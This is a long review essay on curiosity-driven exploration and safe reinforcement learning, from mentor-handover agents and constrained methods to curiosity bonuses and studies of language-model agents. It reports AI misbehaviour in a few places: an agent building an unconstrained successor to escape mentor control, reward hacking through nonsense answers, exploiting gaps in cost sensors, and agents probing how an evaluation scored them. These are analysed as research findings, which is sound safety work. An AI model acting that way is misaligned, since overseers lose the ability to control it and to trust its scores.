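The theorem about asymptotically optimal agents applies to any event, so it covers harm to others as well as the agent's own destruction. For example, either the agent poisons the well or doing so becomes permanently out of reach. A mentor can help with both kinds of harm, but only while in control and only if the mentor avoids both.

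In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) try to extend the protection to the rest of the agent's behaviour. They distinguish an agent that harms itself in an unfamiliar situation from one that acts against people's values because its reward no longer matches what they want. Their agent treats novelty as a warning of both. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Once it is used to good rewards, it therefore expects to have little to gain and much to lose from anything new. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. With L = 199, a 1% chance of receiving −199 forever is enough to bring in the mentor. Mentors also take control at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

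This uses the kind of fear that makes the dogmatic prior a problem. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, with a large enough L, the agent's own reward-seeking policy will never be the first to cause any given event that a short program can recognize from the agent's history of actions and observations. If no mentor ever poisons a well, the agent won't either, but the guarantee covers only harm that can be identified from that history.

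The L required for this protection doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that recognizes the event, so an event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of about 10³⁰ times some unknown constant. A larger L makes the agent hand over control more readily. The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so the protection also stops it from being the first to achieve something simple to describe that no mentor can do, such as an important discovery. The random handovers become rarer only slowly. With the schedule in the proof and a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time after a million steps.

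The ideal agent also cannot be computed exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen call for experiments to find out whether practical versions can be both safe and useful. They also note that their proof does not rule out the agent building a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop.

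## Exploring within safety limits

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent treats anything new as a threat, which also keeps it from making discoveries. Engineers who want robots to learn in the real world usually let them explore on their own instead, but limit the harm the robots may do.

### Why danger attracts a curious agent

A curiosity reward is highest where the agent knows least, which is often near danger. A careful agent seldom goes there, and an accident can end a visit before the agent has learned much. Visit counts for these places stay low and the predictions of an ensemble of models differ, so a bonus based on either measure draws the agent towards the danger.

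Suppose a robot can spend its next trip in a corridor it has visited 99 times or on an unexplored landing beside a staircase. With a bonus of 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier visits, the corridor earns it 0.1 and the landing earns it 1. It has a 5% chance of falling down the stairs, and its designers subtract a fixed penalty K for damage. The trip to the landing is worth 1 − 0.05K, so the robot goes whenever

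1 − 0.05K > 0.1, which means K < 18.

With a penalty of 10, the trip is worth 0.5, so the robot goes. The curiosity reward for visiting a landing fades after a few visits, but if the building has 50 landings, visiting each one just once gives the robot a 92% chance of falling at least once.

The penalty at which the robot's choice changes depends on the risk. If the chance of a fall is 1%, the designers need a penalty of 90. To choose the right penalty, they would have to know how dangerous each place is, which is part of what the robot is exploring to find out. They could set the penalty at 1,000 to be safe, but the robot would then refuse to enter any new place with a risk above 0.09%.

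*From Curiosity to Competence* shows the same conflict in a simulated grid with slippery ice and deadly lava. An agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but it often slid into the lava while trying to learn how the ice behaved. An agent rewarded for empowerment never left its starting position, so it never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death, though the advantage was smaller for agents that learned from images. Empowerment helped because the ice made the agent's moves unpredictable. It would not keep an agent away from a place where the agent had full control and could do a lot of damage.

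### Capping the average harm

A constrained decision process keeps harm separate from reward. The designers give each harmful event a cost and set a limit d, and the agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected total reward and J_c the expected total cost. The cost can include harm to others, such as a poisoned well, even if it would not hinder the agent.

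In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue for making this the standard way to study safe exploration. They oppose fixed penalties because, as the staircase illustrates, a penalty that is too small allows unsafe behaviour and one that is too severe can stop the agent from learning anything. They also object to defining safety as being able to undo every mistake, because that rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. OpenAI released their test suite as *Safety Gym* in 2019, with 18 simulated environments that score reward and cost separately.

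The usual way to enforce the limit is with an adjustable penalty called a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The agent maximizes reward minus λ times cost, and after each round of training the algorithm updates the multiplier:

λ ← max{0, λ + α(J_c − d)},

where α is the step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price for breaking the limit. The price rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

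Suppose the robot's designers allow one fall per 100 trips, start λ at 10 and set α to 10, and the robot always has new landings to explore. A trip to a landing carries a 5% risk of a fall, which is 4 percentage points over the limit, so each trip raises λ by an average of 0.4. After about 20 trips and one fall, λ reaches 18 and the robot goes back to the corridor. Each trip there lowers λ by 0.1, so it soon returns to the landings. In the long run, the robot makes one in five of its trips to the landings and falls at the allowed rate of once per 100 trips.

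Nobody needed to know the risk in advance, but the multiplier could adjust to it only after the robot fell. The method aims to satisfy the limit by the end of training and guarantees nothing about accidents before then. The limit also applies only to the average across runs, so nine harmless runs and one disaster can satisfy it.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes these retreats and returns to the multiplier reacting late, which can make training alternate between breaking the limit and being too cautious. One remedy is PID control, an engineering method that also responds to how large the violation is now and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compares PID control with a newer controller, ADRC, on four simulated driving tasks. The table gives the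 rate of violations during training.

| Task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| CarCircle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarPush | 58% | 71% | 47% |

Even the best method broke the safety limit about half the time on three of the tasks. These agents were pursuing ordinary goals, and a bonus for exploring the unknown would give them another reason to approach danger.

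Setting the limit to zero doesn't solve the problem. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested controllers meant to save energy while keeping a building at a comfortable temperature. Some episodes began outside the comfortable range, so no policy could avoid every violation. In all ten training runs, the multiplier rose to the highest value the software allowed, and the controllers still exceeded the limit.

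Overriding unsafe actions is stricter than penalizing them. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a safety check replaces any action it predicts will be unsafe, so by construction the agent commits no hard violations. With a penalty multiplier instead, a simulated quadrotor drone had a hard violation rate of 35% at its best and 59% at the end of training. But an override requires a reliable way to predict which actions are dangerous, and an exploring agent often lacks one.

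### Expanding outward from what is safe

Certified-set methods try to prevent accidents during learning as well. The agent starts from options known to be safe and tries a new one only if its measurements so far show that the new one must be safe too.

The best-known example is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed for choosing among settings such as doses or electrode positions. Each setting has an unknown value, and a setting is safe if its value is at least h. A Gaussian process, a model that gives an estimate and an error range for every untested setting, supplies the predictions. In each round, the algorithm takes four steps:

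1. It calculates a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x) for the value of each setting x.
2. It certifies a setting x′ as safe if some certified setting x satisfies l(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h, where L is the steepest slope the values can have.
3. Among the certified settings, it picks out those that might be the best and those that might help to certify new ones.
4. It tests whichever of these has the widest range between its limits.

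Suppose a doctor is adjusting a nerve stimulator with a dial from 0 to 15. Each setting has a value, which is below 0 if the setting does harm and can't change by more than 1 per notch. The doctor tests setting 2 and measures 3, give or take 0.5, so its true value is at least 2.5 and every setting up to 4.5 must be safe. The doctor then tests setting 4.5 and measures 2, so its true value is at least 1.5 and every setting up to 6 must be safe.

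Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and eventually finds one that is nearly the best it can safely reach. They compared it with a standard algorithm that has no safety limit, using recorded film ratings. For a user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, the standard algorithm's fourth suggestion was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the safety threshold. SafeOpt's first four suggestions were all above it. In a second test, on records of spinal stimulation in injured rats, SafeOpt explored a large part of the safely reachable settings and very rarely chose a bad one, while the standard algorithm soon chose one.

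The proof holds only if the agent has a safe place to start and the values are as smooth as the designers assume. If the value in the dial example could fall by 3 per notch, the value at setting 4.5 might be as low as −5. If the designers cautiously assumed a slope of 10, the first test would show only settings within a quarter of a notch to be safe.

SafeOpt also needs an upper limit on the unknown function's RKHS norm, a measure of how complicated the function is. This limit determines how wide the error ranges must be. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) finds that setting it too low can easily lead to unsafe tests, while setting it much too high can leave the algorithm stuck. People rarely know a good value. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), earlier implementations appear to have replaced the proven error ranges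 with rules of thumb, so the safety proof did not cover them. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from data, so users don't have to guess it, but the method still requires assumptions about the function.

### Rewarding knowledge of where danger begins

SafeOpt looks for settings that might enlarge the safe set, without measuring how much each test would reveal. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) turns this into an information reward. For every certified setting x and every other setting z, the algorithm calculates

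I(result of testing x; whether z is safe),

and then tests the x that can reveal the most about any single z.

Suppose the doctor thinks setting 7 is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, an uncertainty of 1 bit. Testing setting 6 would change the probability that setting 7 is safe to either 90% or 10%, so the doctor expects to gain 0.53 bits. Testing setting 2 again would change it only to 55% or 45%, a gain of 0.007 bits. The algorithm therefore tests setting 6. Early on, it mostly tests settings at the boundary of the safe set, then tests settings inside the set when those tests become more informative.

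The reward covers one yes-or-no question about each setting, so once the algorithm knows the answer, it earns nothing more from that setting, even if trying it would be interesting. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) proves that this rule eventually identifies every setting that the agent can certify as safe by expanding from its starting point. The algorithm doesn't need the slope L, but its safety still depends on the Gaussian process having correct error ranges.

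### Seeking uncertainty while assuming the worst

A robot has to choose whole sequences of actions, and each one affects where it can go next. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, combine a curiosity reward with a pessimistic limit for this case. Their agent keeps a set of world models that fit its data, and chooses the policy that solves

maximize expected Σ σ(s, a) subject to J_c(π, f) ≤ d for every plausible model f,

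where σ(s, a) is how unsure the agent is about the result of action a in state s. After exploring in this way for a fixed number of episodes, it switches to the outside task.

Suppose the limit is 5 and two world models fit the data equally well.

| Route | Total uncertainty | Cost under model 1 | Cost under model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Side road | 0.9 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Cliff path | 1.5 | 1 | 8 |

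An agent that averaged the two costs would get 4.5 and take the cliff path. ActSafe rejects that path because its cost under model 2 is 8, and takes the side road instead. If what it learns there rules out model 2, it can then take the cliff path.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof assumes a safe starting policy, smooth dynamics and a calibrated model, one whose error ranges contain the truth as often as they should. In two simulated balancing tasks with Gaussian processes, the agent incurred no cost during exploration. A version that used only the average model exceeded the limit, as did an earlier curious agent that was not designed to respect one. The safe agent earned less reward than either.

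For camera images, the researchers used neural networks and gave the agent 200,000 steps of experience before enforcing the limit. The agent then broke the limit much less than earlier methods did, but still broke it sometimes. The result is useful for a robot that can practise under supervision first, but it doesn't cover safety during that warm-up.

Two newer methods have worked on a real robot. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) give the agent a cautious policy to fall back on. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the cost so far is 4 and the estimate is 7, the total of 11 exceeds a limit of 10, so the cautious policy takes over. The agent plans in a simulation that ends whenever the cautious policy would take over, so it learns to avoid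 these interruptions where a safe alternative earns more. It also gets a bonus for uncertainty.

The researchers tested this on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting with a policy trained in a simulator. After learning on the real track, it earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy. Over five repetitions, average cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

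*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exploration bonus with a quota. The agent maximizes its task reward, but each policy must encounter at least a set amount of uncertainty and stay within the cost limit in every sampled world model. If the best policy for the task already meets the quota, the agent doesn't explore further. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet it.

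On the same kind of car, they began with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy, then trained for 75 episodes in each of three runs. The car improved on the original policy and kept its average cost within the limit of 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs. Vignola and colleagues prove their safety theorem for Gaussian processes and say it does not cover the car's neural networks, so the evidence for the car's safety comes from these few runs.

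### When safety needs curiosity

An agent that avoids every informative risk can remain stuck with a poor policy. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a variant that always tested the most promising certified setting. The variant was just as safe but sometimes stopped at a mediocre setting, because it didn't test low-value settings near the boundary. Those tests would have certified better settings further out. Similarly, when rewards were rare, ActSafe did much better than an agent that had the same kind of safety limit but pursued only the task.

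An agent needs to know where danger begins in order to avoid it, so curiosity about that limit helps safety, but curiosity about what happens past the limit conflicts with it. A chemist can find the temperature at which a reaction becomes explosive by approaching it in small steps, and knowing that temperature makes the laboratory safer. But an agent rewarded for all information would also want to know how the fragments fly, and it could learn most about that by causing an explosion.

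Sometimes an agent cannot safely get the knowledge it needs. Suppose the settings between 7 and 8 on the doctor's dial are harmful, but setting 14 is the best. SafeOpt can approach 7 but can never certify a setting beyond the harmful range as safe. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm restricted to safe tests can do better under the same assumptions. The method from Vignola and colleagues has the same problem with policies, because a safe and excellent policy may be unreachable through a series of small, safe changes.

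Someone has to accept a risky test or bring in knowledge from elsewhere, such as a simulator, earlier records or a mentor, because making the agent more curious or more cautious doesn't help. All the guarantees for certified-set and combined methods depend on a safe starting point, which is also knowledge of this kind.

### Whether a limit tames the drive

A limit changes what the agent may do but not what it is rewarded for. With a multiplier, the agent can still take a dangerous action when the reward for the information exceeds the current penalty, and the staircase robot uses its whole allowance of falls. A certified set is stronger because the agent cannot choose an unsafe option, however much information it offers. But information outside the set is still rewarded just as much, so the agent gains from anything that enlarges the set.

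An agent can legitimately enlarge the area it is allowed to explore by testing the boundary, but it could also do so by making danger look smaller. In the race-car experiments, a motion-capture system measured danger as the energy the car lost in collisions with the tyres. A collision that the system missed would count as harmless.

Wendl and colleagues write that separating reward from safety prevents agents from exploiting the reward through harmful behaviour. This holds only for harms that the cost function counts. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want. They reply that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" applies to almost any task, so designers can reuse it when the reward changes. That is a good reason to use constraints, but they can still omit some harms.

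None of these experiments tested whether a curious agent would tamper with its safety limit, because the agents had no practical way to do so. But a curious agent can get around a limit without trying to. Suppose its model correctly identifies 99 out of 100 dangerous routes. If the one it misclassifies as safe also looks the most informative, the agent takes that route first. An agent that seeks uncertainty is drawn to places where its model, and therefore its estimate of danger, is least reliable.

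A quota reduces this pressure, because an agent that has met it gains nothing by looking for more uncertainty. The designers then have to decide how large the quota should be. In Vignola and colleagues' simulations, a very small quota slowed learning. A quota that was too large soon became impossible to meet safely, so the agent stopped exploring early and performed worse.

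## Curiosity in language-model agents

Developers often train language models to reason by giving them mathematics or programming problems and rewarding correct answers. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In time, the model tends to settle on a few approaches and stop trying others, including some that might have solved harder problems. A curiosity bonus can keep the model trying new approaches.

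### Rewarding answers the model finds unlikely

In *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried to count how often a model had used each line of reasoning. They converted every answer into a list of numbers and sorted the lists into cells, so that answers in rarely visited cells could earn a bonus. Most answers fell into the same few cells, so the counts hardly distinguished one answer from another.

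They turned instead to how unlikely the model found its own answer. A language model writes in word-pieces called tokens, and gives every possible next token a probability. For an answer o of T tokens to a question q, the bonus is

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁),

where π is the model's probability for each token, given the question and the tokens before it. This is the answer's average surprisal per token. The total reward is

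r̃ = r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB),

where r is the ordinary reward for the answer, α scales the bonus, κ caps it at a fraction of r, and the weight ω falls during training.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with ω = α = 1 and κ = 4, so the bonus cannot exceed 0.25. All logarithms are natural.

| Answer | Probability of each token | Bonus before the cap | Total reward |
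|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and familiar | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Correct and unfamiliar | 0.6 | 0.51 | 1.25 |
| Wrong and hesitant | 0.6 | 0.51 | −0.75 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.9 | 0.11 | −0.89 |

Training therefore favours unfamiliar answers that are right and penalises confident mistakes most. Without the cap, a model could earn reward by writing improbable nonsense, which Dai and colleagues recognise as reward hacking.

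The bonus raised the average accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on four sets of mathematics problems from 48.2% to 50.6%. The gain disappeared when the bonus stayed at full strength throughout training, and was largest when the bonus stayed strong at first and then stopped abruptly. With the bonus, the model also remained less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, a difference that gradually disappeared in ordinary training.

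A second version of the method uses critics, networks that predict an answer's score. Each critic trains on a different sample of the data, and the model earns a bonus where the critics disagree. With 16 critics, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6%, but using only two made almost no difference.

The bonus for unlikely answers resembles the surprisal rewards given to game-playing agents, but it measures how unlikely the model's own words were instead of how unexpected the world's response was. A model that gives "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities earns a bonus for writing either one, but learns no mathematics from the choice. The critics are closer to the older approach because they predict a score that comes from outside the model.

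### Rewarding useful searches and questions

Other bonuses reward a model for what it finds out from a search engine or a person. A reward for the final answer alone doesn't show which of several searches helped. *A²TGPO* (2026) therefore measures how much each search changes the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, a measure taken from an earlier method, IGPO. If a search raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the change is 0.3, and if a misleading page then lowers it to 0.4, the change is −0.1. Before any rescaling, the changes add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so the model gains no extra reward from being misled and then corrected.

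*A²TGPO* calls this "information gain", but it differs from Bayesian surprise. A page that made the model confident in a wrong answer would produce a large Bayesian surprise, because it would change the model's beliefs a great deal, but here it would reduce the reward. The method also works only when the trainers already know the answer.

*Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards the overlap between the text a model retrieves and the known answer. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) has a second model answer the question after every search, using the evidence collected so far, and rewards that search for any improvement in the answer. It uses this reward instead of measures based on a model's own probabilities, which may be unreliable, according to the paper.

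*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) applies a similar reward to questions that an assistant asks a user. Part of the reward is

α × min(number of new pieces of information, cap).

With a cap of 3, the assistant earns the same reward for a question that draws out five useful facts as for one that draws out three. This prevents a single very productive question from dominating the training. The assistant also earns reward for where the question is likely to lead, and loses some if the question reveals nothing new.

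These methods reward only information that bears on a question somebody has set. A page about an unrelated discovery earns no reward, however much the model could learn from it. The methods therefore teach a model to value information as a means to an answer. A model may learn even this without a bonus for information. *LOTAPO* (2026) cites Search-R1, a 2025 system in which a reward for the outcome alone taught a model to search several times before answering.

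### Five conditions for curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, argue that current language-model agents "do not explore curiously; they explore stochastically". Generating many answers, adding randomness or searching a tree of ideas draws different samples from a model without changing it. Amayuelas and colleagues define curiosity by the first four conditions in the table, and an agent that also meets the last one is curious in an open-ended way. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time.

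| Condition | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. | Ask for a prediction before each action and compare it with the result. |
| It improves those predictions from what it observes during the task. | Check that its errors on new cases fall by more than those of an agent that did not see the observations. |
| It chooses actions by how much it expects them to improve its predictions. | Offer actions of similar value for the task. The agent should prefer the more informative one, and lose this preference once the curiosity signal is gone. |
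| It keeps the improvement beyond the context window. | Clear the context but keep the agent's other memory. Accuracy should survive this, but not the loss of both. |
| It decides for itself what to investigate. | None |

The bonus for unlikely answers doesn't meet this standard, because it involves no prediction about an environment. Agents such as Reflexion and Voyager, which store notes on past failures or a library of skills, learn from experience but don't choose actions for what the results would teach them. Automated researchers such as The AI Scientist choose many of their own sub-questions, although people still define the overall problem.

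The test for choosing actions in order to learn is the most useful one for deciding whether an agent wants information. It compares actions that are equally good for the task, so something other than the task has to explain a preference for the informative ones. The second half of the test, which requires this preference to disappear when researchers remove the curiosity bonus, is less convincing. If training had turned the bonus into a goal of the agent's own, the agent would probably keep preferring informative actions, and would fail the test even though it had come to value information for its own sake.

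### Whether learning within the context window counts

Some researchers describe in-context learning, which leaves a model's weights unchanged, as implicit Bayesian inference. On this view, an agent learns from experience when it runs a command and reads the result.

A language model's fixed weights don't rule out learning. Bayes' rule is also a fixed procedure for turning a history into a prediction, and an ideal Bayesian agent learns by applying it to a longer and longer history. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that learning in context can satisfy the conditions of predicting the environment and improving those predictions. But they argue that it doesn't make the agent choose actions in order to learn, and that the improvement disappears when the observations leave the context window.

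There is a strong argument that curiosity involves choosing actions in order to learn, since a student who learns from whatever the teacher puts on the board need not be curious. A policy can use a model's in-context learning as a reward, but Elmoznino and colleagues found that this approximates information gain only when the agent's actions don't change the conditions for its next observation.

The point about memory is weaker, because an agent whose whole investigation fits in its context window loses nothing while the investigation lasts, and one that writes its findings to a file can read them again later. Amayuelas and colleagues also concede that some systems may contain predictive components that inspecting the design would not reveal. They say the right conclusion about those systems is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in them, which is more cautious than saying that current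 agents lack it.

### When prediction error beats learning progress

One system that Amayuelas and colleagues offer as an example of the first four conditions is WorldLLM. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, built it from three parts:

- A language model predicts what will happen next in a text game, using a list of written hypotheses in its prompt.
- The same kind of model proposes new lists of hypotheses, and the system tends to keep those that predict recent observations better.
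- A small neural network plays the game and earns a curiosity reward for the observations it collects.

In the game, water makes seeds grow, a grown plant makes a small baby animal grow, and a large baby animal needs two. The researchers compared different rewards for the player. In the table, a score of 0 means the hypotheses didn't improve the predictions on average, and 1 means the predictions were perfect throughout.

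| Player's reward | Growing a plant | Growing a small animal | Growing a large animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Learning progress, averaged by type of event | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Learning progress on each observation | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| None (random play) | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Learning progress worked poorly as a reward because the model rarely changed. The reward compared how well the old and new lists of hypotheses predicted an observation, so it was zero whenever the system kept the old list. The system accepted about 20% of proposed lists early on and about 2% later. With almost no reward to guide it, the player ended up acting at random. Averaging progress over each type of event helped, but the researchers had to define the types by hand.

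Prediction error also had an advantage specific to this game. Complicated events had longer descriptions, which were harder to predict, so the largest errors led the player to the events most worth studying. Levy and colleagues don't expect this to hold in more complex environments, so the result doesn't remove the noisy-TV problem. It does show that a reward for learning progress needs a learner that improves in frequent, measurable steps.

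The system's knowledge was also narrower than it looked. When the researchers reworded the game's messages, the hypotheses no longer helped to predict any of the growing events. Many of the hypotheses had quoted examples from the game word for word.

### Steering research by surprise

AutoDiscovery applies a similar idea to real data. People give it a dataset but no question, and it looks for hypotheses that change a language model's mind. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, describe a cycle of five steps:

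1. The model designs an experiment on the data and states a hypothesis about the result.
2. The system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, and counts the yeses.
3. The model writes and runs code to carry out the experiment.
4. The system shows the model the results and asks another 30 times.
5. If the estimated belief has crossed 50% in either direction, the hypothesis counts as a surprise, and the search becomes more likely to continue from it.

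If the model says yes k times out of n before the experiment and k′ times afterwards, the estimates are

belief before = (1 + k) / (2 + n),
belief after = (1 + k + k′) / (2 + 2n).

Suppose the model outputs "yes" 24 times before the experiment, which gives a belief of 25/32, or 78%. If it outputs "yes" only 3 times afterwards, the belief falls to 28/62, or 45%, and the result counts as a surprise. If it outputs "yes" 10 times, the belief falls only to 56%, and the result doesn't count as a surprise.

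The formula combines both sets of answers because the model's later answers tend not to reflect its earlier ones. GPT-4o, the model in the main experiments, initially put the probability that health strongly predicts lifespan at 96%. After 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its new answers alone gave 51%, while the formula gave 74%. If the facts had balanced exactly, Bayes' rule would have left the probability at 96%. This is only one example, but it is a reason to doubt that in-context learning is reliably Bayesian.

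Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods, and did best on 17 of the datasets. They also asked people with graduate degrees to assess hypotheses from four datasets. About 67% of those that AutoDiscovery had found by belief change also surprised these people. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model called surprising, interesting or useful, the figures were 11%, 15% and 21%.

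But people did not rate AutoDiscovery's surprising hypotheses as more interesting or useful than those produced with other rewards. On scales from 0 to 1, AutoDiscovery's hypotheses scored 0.73 for interest and 0.79 for usefulness, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 and 0.78 to 0.80 for the others. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure well. The ratings are equally consistent with the view that surprising a model adds nothing to a hypothesis's scientific worth.

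The main argument for surprise comes from a 2023 study by Feng Shi and James Evans, which found that research with surprising combinations of contents and contexts tends to have more impact. But published research has already passed some checks, unlike a machine's surprises.

A model can be surprised by a fact specialists have known for decades, or by a fluke. If none of 500 hypotheses were true and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 25 would still appear true, and a search for surprises would tend to select them. Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 hypotheses from one dataset and judged about 98% of the experiments valid and 98% of the code faithful to the plan, but a valid experiment can still produce a fluke. More of the surprises turned belief into disbelief than the reverse, and some of these may be mistaken, because a small dataset can easily fail to show a real effect.

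AutoDiscovery can also reward the same surprising finding more than once if it reappears elsewhere in the search. Its language model doesn't retain the experiments' results, and the system prompts it for its initial belief using only the text of the hypothesis. An agent can similarly be rewarded for relearning what it forgot. The system removes duplicates only after the search ends, although there were few in practice.

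Surprise is a reasonable basis for choosing what to check next, because a result the model already predicted is less likely to give it new information. But surprise is a poor measure of a finding's value, and people still have to judge whether each surprising result is true, new and important.

### Discoveries that agents ignore

Ordinary language-model agents sometimes fail to use information they have already found. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them during a task. In two sets of programming and computer tasks, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

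They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning, with ten attempts per task. The table gives the range across models.

| Tasks | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it opened or ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

In AppWorld, the help text appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's attempts, but the agent used the command in 0.5%. Agents succeeded much more often when the researchers put the solution directly in the user's request, so they could use a solution when they paid attention to it.

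Suspicion of a trap probably doesn't explain why the agents left solutions unused. Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what the agents wrote after seeing a solution they didn't use, and it found no case where an agent rejected the solution out of suspicion. In most cases the agents never mentioned the solution. This is fairly good evidence against deliberate avoidance, although an agent's written reasoning may leave out things that influence the agent.

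On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened or ran the planted solution more often when it reasoned more, in 37% of attempts with a lot of reasoning and 11% with little. Giving agents a dedicated file editor led them to complete more tasks but use fewer of the solutions they saw. Narrow training also seemed to make agents less attentive. A model trained on AppWorld tasks completed 44.2% of them at the first attempt, compared with 34.5% for a model trained on a wider range, but used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%).

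Engländer and colleagues suspect that training teaches agents to look for what they expect, because the results in their training examples nearly always fit the plan. The researchers tried three kinds of further training to correct this, and none worked. The models they tested are weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date.

The paper calls what the agents lack "environmental curiosity", but the experiment doesn't test whether an agent values information for its own sake. An agent that cared only about finishing the task would still have had good reason to open the file, so leaving it unopened was a failure to use information as a means to that end.

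### Wanting information for a purpose

A language model can learn to seek information without a curiosity bonus in training, and a bonus does not guarantee that it will. Dai and colleagues gave their model a curiosity bonus, and it learned to vary its answers but not to investigate anything. Search-R1 learned to look things up without such a bonus, because doing so led to correct answers. As with any reward, training a model on a bonus for information does not necessarily make information its goal.

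Agents may also seek information their developers did not intend them to seek. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August 2026 that the actions of agents involved in a July incident seemed aimed mainly at learning how an evaluation was scoring them.

That kind of information helps any agent that wants a high score, whatever the task and whether or not the agent is curious. The finding is therefore evidence that agents can pursue information as a means, which can be explained without a drive to know. To provide evidence of curiosity as a final goal, the agents would have to seek facts that could not affect their scores, and keep seeking them even when the search itself lowered those scores.
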